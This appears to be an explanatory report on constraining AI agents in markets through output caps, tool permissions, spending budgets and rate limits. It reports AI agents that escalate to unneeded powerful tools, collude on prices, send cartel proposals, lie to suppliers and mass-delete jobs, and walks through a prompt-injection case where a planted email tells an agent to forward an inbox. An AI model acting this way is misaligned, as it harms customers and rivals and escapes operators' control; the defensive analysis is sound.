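| | Total output | Profit per seller | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
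|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, θ = 1/5 on both sides | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| Common cap of 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Common cap of 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The cap of 1/3 raises the two sellers' combined profit by 0.062 and leaves customers 0.098 worse off. The cap of 1/4 is worse for customers, because under it the two sellers together produce 1/2 and earn 1/4, exactly as a monopolist in this market would. They get a cartel's profits without having to make an agreement or trust each other to keep it. Sellers would therefore have good reason to lobby for such a cap and present it as a safety measure.

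Even aggression that drives a rival out can lower prices in this model. Kolumbus and Nisan find that a seller with a large enough cost advantage may understate its cost so much that the other stops producing. The survivor still produces more than the two did together when both reported truthfully. But buyers can count on this benefit only while the survivor keeps its aggressive agent, and with no rival left, the survivor would do better to replace that agent.

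The harm to customers comes from limiting output. A cap that stopped an agent from altering patients' records or attacking someone else's software would do no comparable harm.

An upper limit on output also does nothing about agents that produce too little. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put language-model agents in markets where firms choose both output and investment. The agents could see total production, prices and their own profits, but not the formula connecting them. They held output down without communicating, and prices sometimes reached 200 percent of the Nash level.

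Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, since the agents competed well against opponents with fixed or best-reply strategies and chose their own investment close to the optimum. Deshpande and Jacobson restored competitive prices by requiring the few largest firms to use best-reply strategies. In the two-seller model, that would mean requiring $\theta = 0$ and a short horizon. A cap on the size of an agent's actions cannot impose this requirement, because it concerns how the agent decides.

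### Sellers that compete on price

Fershtman and Judd get the opposite result when sellers of similar but not identical products choose prices instead of quantities. If one seller charges more, the other's best reply is to charge more too. Each principal therefore wants an agent that is less aggressive than itself, and pays its manager to keep sales low.

A numerical example shows the size of the effect. Let each seller's sales be $1 - p_i + p_j/2$, where $p$ is the price above unit cost, and let the agent again maximise profit plus $\theta$ times output. With two unbiased agents, both sellers charge 0.667 and earn 0.444. When the principals choose freely, they pick $\theta = -1/11$, the price rises to 0.727 and profits rise to 0.463. Both principals gain and customers pay for it. (Several models in Vending-Bench formed cartels by email, but these sellers reach higher prices without exchanging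 a message.)

The useful cap in such a market is a maximum price, because selection favors softer agents, which charge more. With a common ceiling of 0.667, every agent with $\theta \le 0$ charges the same price, so being softer no longer raises profit, and customers are better off than without the ceiling. A minimum price would prevent undercutting, which selection doesn't favor here, and a floor high enough to matter would only raise prices further. The designer of a cap therefore has to know which behavior selection favors before deciding which actions to remove.

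Which agent the principal chooses also depends on which profits it compares. Suppose one price-setting agent has $\theta = 0.1$ and its rival is unbiased. The aggressive agent earns 0.438, less than the 0.444 it would have earned without the bias, but its rival earns only 0.427. A principal that compares its own profit across trials will reject the aggressive agent, but one that keeps whichever agent earns more than its rival will choose it. A leaderboard that ranks agents by wins will also favor it.

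### Misaligned agents and failed cooperation

The sellers in the quantity game lose money for two reasons: failures of control and failures of cooperation. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the two formally. In a *delegation game*, several principals each have one agent, and only the agents act. The agents have one set of payoffs and the principals have another. Control fails when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the beach road. Cooperation fails when two cars each follow their passenger's wishes and get stuck in the same traffic jam.

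Sourbut and colleagues divide each failure further, into a problem of alignment (whether preferences match) and one of capability (how well the agents pursue them). They then bound the welfare that principals lose. When the agents' payoffs are all on the same scale relative to their principals', the bound is

$$\hat w_\star - \hat w \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1 - IA_i) + r\left[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\right].$$

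The left side is the gap between the best average payoff the $n$ principals could have had and the one they got. On the right, $IA_i$ measures how well agent $i$'s preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite to 1 for identical, and $\hat m_i$ is the strength of that principal's preferences. The difference $w_0 - w_\epsilon$ is what the agents may lose through their own mistakes. The last term is what they lose by failing to cooperate. In it, $w_\star$ is their best possible average payoff, $w_0$ is their payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, and $CC$ rises from 0 to 1 as they cooperate better. $K$ and $r$ are scaling constants.

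With two unbiased sellers, the alignment and mistake terms are zero. Each seller still earns 0.111 instead of the possible 0.125, and the 0.014 difference comes entirely from their failure to cooperate. When both sellers are biased, each earns a further 0.031 less. A common cap of 1/3 recovers the 0.031, and a cap of 1/4 recovers both amounts. As the surplus table showed, recovering the sellers' losses does not necessarily help the public. The bound leaves out customers because they are not principals in this game.

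Sourbut and colleagues also show that cooperation failures can be far larger than this. In some games, the only equilibrium yields almost none of the available welfare, even though every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. In their simulations of small random games, welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability.

They do not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, which is the subject of strategic delegation. The difference affects the remedy. Better training methods should help if agents are misaligned by accident, but the two sellers want the misalignment. Even with perfect control over its agent's goals, each seller will choose $\theta = 1/5$.

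### Finding a restriction that treats everyone alike

Oesterle and Sharon (2022), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, offer a method of searching for a common cap: a set of permitted actions, identical for all players, that makes the worst Nash equilibrium as good as possible by a chosen measure of social benefit. Requiring identical rules makes the problem harder, because a regulator who could set different rules for each player could permit each player only one action and so dictate the outcome.

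Their algorithm, SOAR, begins with every action permitted and finds the worst equilibrium. That equilibrium remains under any restriction that permits all of its actions, so an improvement has to forbid at least one of them. SOAR therefore tries removing a small interval around each of these actions, finds the worst equilibrium of each reduced game, and repeats until nothing is left to remove. It returns the best restriction it found.

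One of Oesterle and Sharon's examples is the two-seller market in different units. Unbiased sellers each produce 36 and earn 1,296. A cap of 27 raises their earnings to 1,458, the same 12.5 percent gain as moving from 1/3 to 1/4 above. SOAR consistently came close to this gain across markets of different sizes. The restriction they derive as optimal forbids only outputs from 1/4 up to 1/2 in the units used here, whereas a simple ceiling would also forbid higher outputs. It is the least restrictive rule that achieves the gain.

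That gap works only if the agents are unbiased. When the rival produces 1/4, an unbiased agent is indifferent between 1/4 and 1/2, so an agent with any positive bias chooses 1/2. The unbiased rival stays at 1/4, so the biased agent earns 1/8 and the rival earns 1/16, the same as with one aggressive agent and no cap. A plain ceiling of 1/4 forbids more actions but works for both kinds of agent. If a cap is there because selection may favour biased agents, its designer should test it against such agents, even if that means forbidding actions an unbiased agent would never take.

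SOAR also requires knowing every player's payoffs in advance and being able to calculate the equilibria, and it handles only actions that a single number can describe. In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) goes on to study restrictions that change over time.

Oesterle and Sharon measure social benefit by adding up the players' payoffs, which leaves out customers' benefit in the market example. Their theory allows any other measure. If the measure were total surplus, the best common restriction on two unbiased sellers would require each to produce at least 1/2. The margin would then fall to zero, so the sellers would earn nothing, and total surplus would reach its maximum of 0.5.

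## Restricting permissions and tools

Permissions limit which kinds of action an agent can take, whereas a ceiling on output limits how much it does. Setting a ceiling well requires knowing the market, but a company can decide without that knowledge that a pricing agent shouldn't edit payroll records. Researchers who adapt permissions to AI agents mostly want to stop outsiders from hijacking the agents. The same checks also work on an agent that chooses a harmful action by itself, because they don't depend on the motive behind the action.

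### One tool call, from proposal to execution

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request that names a tool, such as "send email", and fills in the tool's arguments, such as the recipient and the message. Ordinary software then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Before the tool runs, a permission check compares its name and arguments with a policy, then allows the call, refuses it, or refers it to a person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's output as a proposal and leaves the surrounding system to decide whether to carry it out.

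The decision to allow an action has to be made outside the model because a model does not reliably obey rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a guard that stops 99 percent of forbidden requests still lets through 1 percent, which an attacker can exploit. Even without an attacker, choosing candidates by their results can favor one that gets past the guard. If each of 100 candidates independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If doing so improves its results enough, the principal keeps that candidate.

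Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a permission system for agents, which they revised in 2026. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The email asks for a summary of the user's 20 most recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. By this point, the agent's policy consists of four rules:

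- It can search for emails with the sender and subject that the user gave.
- It can look up the user's Slack details.
- It can read the 20 most recent emails.
- It can send Slack messages, with any text, to the user's own account.

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the agent cannot forward the inbox even if the planted instruction fools it. The agent receives an error message that explains why the call was blocked and suggests trying something else, and it goes on to post the summary. A policy can also contain rules that forbid a call, which override the rules that allow it. Progent can also end the run or alert the user when it blocks a call.

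Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which has office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to fool, but Progent also cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

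It matters a great deal which arguments an agent can pass to its tools. AgentDojo includes a simpler defence, which uses a model to pick the tools a task needs and removes the others. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and prevented more useful work. Under this defence, an agent that needs to send one email can still email anybody. If the filter wrongly removes the email tool, the agent can't do the task at all.

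### Where a limit can apply

Progent checks a tool call after the agent has proposed it. An operator can also step in earlier by deciding which tools the agent sees. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) introduces risk-aware causal gating, which hides a risky tool until the task needs it and someone has authorised it.

Each tool comes with a description of what must be true before it runs, what it produces, how risky it is and which approvals it requires. At every step, the software searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in the chain. The cost of a chain $\pi$ is

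$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \text{risk}_i,$$

where each tool's basic cost $c_i$ is 1 and its risk is 0, 1 or 4. With the default $\lambda = 2$, a high-risk tool adds 8 to the cost, so the software prefers a safe route even if it takes seven more steps. If the best chain does include a risky tool, that tool stays hidden until a trusted source supplies the approval. An agent that is replying to an email, for instance, does not see the "send" tool until another tool has confirmed the recipient. If no tool can supply the approval, the system asks for a person.

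Iyer and Babu tested gating with seven language models on 80 tasks, each with three versions of a planted instruction. When the software showed every tool that the next step needed, regardless of risk, the models made the harmful call in 25 percent of trials. With gating, they never made the harmful call and still completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool.

All seven models produced the same two figures, which suggests that the test reveals little about the models. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves, and 20 of the 80 contained a dangerous shortcut that the simpler filter exposed. The zero result follows from the design, much as the central claim about caps follows from its three conditions. In a more informative test, the planted text could forge the approval and harmful calls returned to 25 percent, so a gate of this kind is only as secure as the process that issues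 approvals.

Limits can also apply to the data that a tool returns. An agent that can read private records and send email can leak those records, because permission to read a file does not restrict where its contents can go. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that label each piece of data by its source and confidentiality, then check the labels whenever a tool would pass the data on. An operator can also have a tool return less data, for example a monthly sales total instead of the customer list.

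Many agents hand parts of a job to *sub-agents*, which are further agents that they start and direct. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should shrink each time an agent hands it on. A sub-agent that only summarises documents has no use for its parent's power to edit them. (Narrow permissions can still add up to a broad one if several agents pool them.)

All these limits have to be applied at an interface where it is clear what each action does. Christodorescu and colleagues note that browser agents often act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot separate buying a product from reading about it. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, where a purchase looks different from a page view.

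### Who writes the policy

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose agent, because its job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs only to read the page. A fixed policy broad enough for both requests would let the agent post comments during the second.

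Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but nothing that an attacker could have planted. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions, checks the condition. Any update that would allow even one new call needs approval, so the set of actions the agent may take cannot grow unless an approver agrees. Only 6 percent of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

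Most of the protection came from the first policy. When Shi and colleagues kept it fixed for the whole task, attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Updating the policy during the task lowered this to 1.0 percent, even when they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

*Progent* also allows fixed policies that apply to every task and take priority over the task-specific ones. An organisation could use one to forbid its agents from changing payroll records, whatever a user asks for.

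*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool results could cause the update process to loosen them. The solver in the revised Progent prevents silent loosening, but a person can still approve a bad expansion of permissions.

A correct policy can also lose some of its limits before it reaches the system that enforces it. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a login credential that permits sending any mail. The mail server checks the credential correctly, but the agent can still send anything to anyone. Surapani and colleagues find the same weakness in OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account. A typical OAuth permission, such as "email.send", cannot specify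 the task, the recipient or the content. Tools can also change after a policy is written. If a tool starts to forward data to an outside company but keeps its name and arguments, the old policy will still allow it.

Zhou and Zhang note that a policy may grant only the permissions an agent's plan needs, yet still grant more than the task needs. Suppose an agent can either analyse some records on the user's own computer or send a larger set to an outside service. A policy written for the second plan would include permissions that the first doesn't need. If the policy follows the agent's plan, the agent can obtain more power by choosing a plan that requires it.

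Selecting agents by their results creates a problem that Progent was not built to handle. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign and that the danger comes from outside. But a principal who asks for the highest possible profit may gain from the agent's aggression, and a policy derived from that request could reasonably allow messages to competitors. A task-specific policy protects the principal from an agent that strays from the task, but somebody other than the principal may have to write the fixed rules that protect rivals and customers from an agent that pursues the task too ruthlessly.

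### Agents that choose more power than they need

Permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The more powerful ones write directly to the database, skip the personnel department or use master credentials to change every company directory at once.

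The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as connection failures, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure of restraint when the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

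Tool failures led GPT-5.2 to use powerful tools in many more tasks. It used one immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. Models were also more willing to bypass a safety check or take on administrator rights than to act on people or systems outside the task.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop it from using powerful tools unnecessarily. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Using a powerful tool that the operator has supplied for a legitimate task doesn't look like complying with a harmful request. Yang and colleagues got better results by rewarding models for retrying ordinary tools and penalising early escalation, which reduced Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use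 of powerful tools to 27.0 percent with little loss of general ability. Prompting models to show restraint helped less, and the effect weakened as errors accumulated.

Perhaps the models simply don't notice which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks on eight models to find out. They labelled each tool as one that reads, writes or administers, and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, and the two together. The largest improvement from labels alone was on Qwen3.5-397B (all figures are percentages of tasks):

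| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

Labels halve the problem by the benchmark's own measure (first column of figures), but they mostly just delay the use of powerful tools (next column). The model tries each ordinary tool once, gets three errors and then uses a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. On DeepSeek-v3.2, labels cut early use of powerful tools from 18.6 to 5.7 percent, but raised their use at any point from 62.9 to 71.3 percent.

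The content of the labels matters. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time instead of its cost did not reduce early escalation on any model. Replacing 30 percent of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the labels' effect on the two small models that Parkinson and colleagues tested, so a model may also follow a wrong label. An attacker who can edit tool descriptions could exploit this.

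These rates depend on the set-up, particularly for small models. Yang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B escalated early in 55.9 percent of tasks. In the rerun, it did so in 12.9 percent and often called tools that did not exist. Results for the larger models differ less between the two studies.

### Removing a tool and asking for restraint

Removing the three powerful tools would have reduced their use to zero. The best combination of labels and instructions left their use at 39.3 percent for Qwen3.5-397B and 2.4 percent for GPT-5.2. A rate of 2.4 percent may be acceptable for a tool that skips a notification, but probably not for one that can overwrite every directory in a company.

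Parkinson and colleagues' baseline results, without labels or a special instruction, also show what selection by results would do with these models:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks with a powerful tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 16.0 |
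| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9 | 7.9 |

The three models that completed the most tasks also used powerful tools the most. A principal who looked only at completed tasks would choose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which used a tool it did not need in almost nine tasks out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would come last, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools.

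If the powerful tools were removed, escalation could no longer raise a model's score. The ranking would depend on which models retry a tool after an error, which is closer to the skill a principal wants. Nobody has run that version of the test, so the new order is unknown. Some models that escalate might retry successfully if they had no alternative, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 might still finish last.

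Removing tools appears to have no downside here only because the benchmark guarantees that ordinary tools are enough. A real administrator sometimes needs to repair a database directly. In such cases the operator can keep the tool hidden until someone approves it, which is safer but adds delay. Labels and instructions are still useful for choosing among the remaining tools, since even a tight policy usually allows more than one way to do a job.

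### A trading agent's permissions

A shop owner could write a short policy for an agent that runs a vending machine. The agent can email customers who have written to it and suppliers on an approved list. It can also order from those suppliers, pay them, and set the prices on its own machine. A person must approve any new supplier. The system blocks everything else, including messages to competitors.

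In Andon Labs' simulations, this policy would have blocked the explicit cartels and the threats between rivals. The approved list would also have protected the principal by holding Claude Opus 4.8's payments to fraudulent wholesalers until a person approved the recipients. The fraudsters might have fooled that person too, but the person could at least have asked questions first.

The list of approved addresses gets harder to write when a competitor is also a supplier, as sometimes happened in Vending-Bench Arena. If the owner approves a rival's address so that the agent can buy cheap stock, the agent can also use it to propose a cartel, while blocking the address prevents both.

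Rivals can also settle on high prices without exchanging messages, so an owner could go further and hide competitors' prices from the agent. That would make it harder for the agent to match a high price, but also harder to undercut one, which customers want it to do.

Deceit is a more basic problem for permissions. Claude Opus 5.5 lied in an email to a new supplier about what it was paying for soda. An honest email would have used the same tool, gone to the same recipient and concerned the same product. Only the figure would have been different, and a permission policy cannot determine which figure is true. Progent's rules can search an email's text for patterns, so a rule could block every message that mentions a price, but it would also block honest bargaining.

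Permissions restrict actions according to the tool, recipient or file involved. When those details are enough to identify a harmful action, as when an agent overwrites a patient's record, a permission can block it. But much aggression lies in the content of an action, which these permissions don't check.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, so they left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their tests. Both attacks steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and a rule that allows hotel bookings allows either one. The low attack success rates they report therefore apply to attacks that a permission system has some chance of catching. Iyer and Babu likewise exclude the misuse of an already authorised tool.

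When an owner chooses agents by their results, permissions can change which kind of aggression is rewarded without rewarding honesty. If email between rivals is blocked, an agent earns nothing from proposing a cartel, but it can still lower its costs with a false quote. The owner may see the cartels disappear and conclude too quickly that the agents have become honest.

An operator can sometimes limit what an agent says by replacing free-text email with a structured tool. For example, the tool could request a quote for a product and quantity, and fill in the current purchase price automatically from the accounts. The agent could then leave the price out but not invent one. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ToolFence, that applies a related idea by checking where the sensitive values in a tool call came from. However, a structured tool removes most of what makes a language model useful in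 a negotiation, because the agent can no longer explain, persuade or answer an unexpected question. The agent could also still mislead with true information. If it can choose which purchase to cite, it could quote the price of one crate bought cheaply in a clearance sale and give a false impression of what the operator usually pays.

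## Spending budgets and rate limits

A permission allows an action no matter how often the agent repeats it. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where Malhotra is an engineer. A cleanup agent was supposed to delete computing jobs that nobody needed, but a fault in one step removed the filter that picked them out. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. It had permission for every deletion because it was using its operator's credentials.

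Removing the permission would have prevented this, but a person would then have had to do all the legitimate deletions. Malhotra prefers to cap the number of jobs the agent can delete per hour, which would have stopped it after a few dozen.

### What a limit can count

The shop owner from the earlier example has an agent that buys stock for a vending machine. The owner could set a limit per action, such as $200 for each order. This prevents a single ruinous purchase, but the agent can still place 50 orders of $199. A limit per period, such as $500 a week, also covers small orders but still allows $26,000 in a year. With a limit on total spending, such as $5,000, the agent can spend no more than that until somebody decides to renew it.

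A spending limit per recipient helps reduce losses from fraud. A limit of $300 per supplier would have kept Claude Opus 4.8's loss on its worthless "membership" to $300. But the agent can still spend more by finding more suppliers. Dakota, a payments company, therefore doesn't let a customer add a payee to an agent's list unless the agent also has an overall spending limit. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

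The owner could also give the agent a prepaid balance with no credit, so that payments fail once the money is gone. This caps total spending only if the agent's earnings go into a different account. In Vending-Bench, agents can spend what they earn. That kind of balance lets whichever agent has earned the most spend the most, however it earned the money.

### The token bucket

Network engineers limit traffic with an algorithm called the *token bucket*, which works equally well for dollars or emails. (Its tokens are units of allowance, whereas the token in Malhotra's title is a login credential.) The bucket gains $r$ tokens an hour, up to a maximum of $B$. An action that needs $S$ tokens goes ahead if the bucket holds at least that many, and the system then removes $S$ tokens. Otherwise, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains, the system can refuse the action, delay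 it, or mark it and let it through. The bucket acts as a cap only if the system refuses or delays the action.

Suppose the bucket starts full and the agent uses $U(T)$ tokens in time $T$. The bucket has gained at most $rT$ and lost $U(T)$, and it can't hold less than nothing, so

$$0 \le B + rT - U(T), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad U(T) \le B + rT.$$

The same bound holds over any later period of length $T$, because the bucket never begins one with more than $B$.

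If a budget holds at most $50 and refills at $10 an hour, an agent can spend at most $50 + $10 × 24 = $290 in a day. Even after a month of inactivity, it can spend only $50 at once. A daily allowance of $290 that resets at midnight is looser, because the agent could spend $290 just before midnight and another $290 just after.

The capacity also limits the size of a single purchase, so this agent could never buy anything for $60. An owner who wants to limit both short bursts and long-run spending can use two buckets and require every purchase to satisfy both. A second bucket that holds $150 and refills at $2 an hour would make no difference for the first 12 hours, but would cut the most the agent can spend in a week from $1,730 to $486.

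If the owner runs 20 agents, each with its own $50 bucket, together they can spend 20 × $290 = $5,800 in a day, including $1,000 in the first minute. Every agent is within its limit, but the owner may not have meant to risk that much, so the total needs its own limit.

A single shared bucket would bring the total back to $290, but one agent could empty it on purpose and leave the other 19 unable to buy anything. If the owner then kept the agent that earned most, the cap would have made emptying the bucket the winning strategy. Splitting the allowance equally prevents this, but leaves each agent with a capacity of $2.50, too little for most orders. A better arrangement keeps the individual buckets and adds a common one with, for example, a capacity of $200 and a refill of $40 an hour. The agents can then spend $1,160 a day between them, and no agent can take more than a quarter of it.

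Separate limits also require a reliable way to tell agents apart. Malhotra warns that an agent that reports its own identity can use up the allowance for "Sachin" and return as "Sachin two" with a new one. At Anthropic, a program outside the agent attaches an identity to every request the agent sends. Any jobs the agent starts carry the same identity, so the system can count them against the same budget.

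### Payment mandates

An owner's spending limits work only if someone checks them before a payment goes through. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for making these checks across companies. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal.

The protocol uses *mandates*, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. A user who is present can approve the exact purchase. A user who will be away signs an *open mandate*, which sets limits in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens next:

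1. The agent finds the goods and gets a signed checkout from the merchant.
2. It fills in a *closed mandate* for that purchase and signs it with its own key.
3. The credential provider, which controls access to the user's means of payment, compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one.
4. If the purchase is within the limits, the provider releases a payment credential. The merchant separately checks that the user authorised these goods.

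Ordinary software has to do the checking, even at a company that uses language models for everything else. The agent drafts the limits in the open mandate, but the user approves them on a screen that no language model controls.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including payment size, permitted payees, dates, number of payments and total budget. In its worked example, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one named merchant, the permission expires after an hour, and the agent spends $199.

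To enforce a total budget, the verifier must keep a record of earlier payments under the same mandate and add each new payment to their total. AP2 also forbids agents from presenting an open mandate again unless they have received a rejection. But that rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere describes the agent as a potential attacker. Without the verifier's record, the budget would limit spending only if the agent behaved well.

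The specification expresses payments in cents, but its sample budget is "1000.00", apparently in dollars. A verifier that compared the two without converting them would enforce a budget of $10 instead of $1,000.

Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. A user who signs separate mandates for five agents gives out five budgets, so the total again needs its own limit, perhaps at the bank. The mandates mainly protect the payer. An agent that lies to a supplier to get a discount makes a smaller payment, which passes every check more easily than an honest agent's payment would.

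### Limits on writing and deleting

Money is easy to count, but an agent can do a lot of damage without spending any. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes limits for agents that work on software projects. These agents can only read, so to write anything, such as a comment or an assignment, they send a request to a separate system, which checks and counts it.

By default, an agent can assign work to only one other agent per run and start only one other workflow. GitHub chose these limits because agents that start agents can multiply. If each agent started three more, the tenth generation would contain 59,049 agents, while a limit of one keeps each generation to a single agent. Project owners can raise the limits, but they can't turn off the built-in delays of ten seconds between assignments and five seconds between workflow launches. A ten-second delay would still allow 8,640 assignments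 a day, so it mainly gives people time to notice a problem.

GitHub also lets owners limit how often a person can trigger these agents, for example to five runs an hour. By default, everyone with write access to the project is exempt, so the limit restricts outsiders rather than the people with the most power over the project.

After the mass deletion, a team near Malhotra's at Anthropic set an hourly limit on deletions for each type of resource in each part of the system. A person can override the limit in an emergency, but not from inside an agent's session. Routine cleanup needs no approval because the allowance refills. Malhotra also writes guidance for agents, and estimates that a sentence of guidance works about 80 percent of the time. The software that enforces the limits refuses any request that exceeds them, however the agent justifies it.

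Malhotra also counts actions that are harmless one at a time. An agent that investigates failed tests once opened dozens of separate investigations, each reasonable, into what was a single fault. An alarm on the hourly count alerted an engineer. An operator can use counts like these to decide where to put a cap, though the alarm itself blocks nothing.

*Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, recommends separate budgets for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. It also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget and cutting off sessions stuck in a loop. As with the limits at GitHub and Anthropic, the checks run outside the agent and before the action. All three companies mostly had accidents and runaway costs in mind, but a counter also stops a deliberate flood of actions.

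### Knight Capital and the market access rule

US stockbrokers have had to limit their trading software since 2011. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and nobody noticed that it had missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that split large orders into small ones. A counter had originally stopped the function once an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new orders happened to switch the function back on, and it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want,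 and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The account in which these positions built up had a $2 million ceiling, but Knight had not connected the ceiling to the software that sent the orders. The position grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so a working ceiling would have stopped the orders almost immediately.

Knight relied on people instead. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the position grow on a screen that didn't show the limits. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them fail in the same way.

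Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, already prohibited this. It requires brokers to reject any order that would take them or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Brokers must also reject orders of unreasonable size or price and those that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so a customer can't loosen them. When the SEC proposed the rule, it said the checks would have to be automatic and take place before an order reached an exchange.

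Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, it mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the order software failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

Other firms connected their limits but set them far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports at least 15 disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, all after Knight's loss. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists unreasonable limits among the faults it finds, along with exempting some types of order from the checks.

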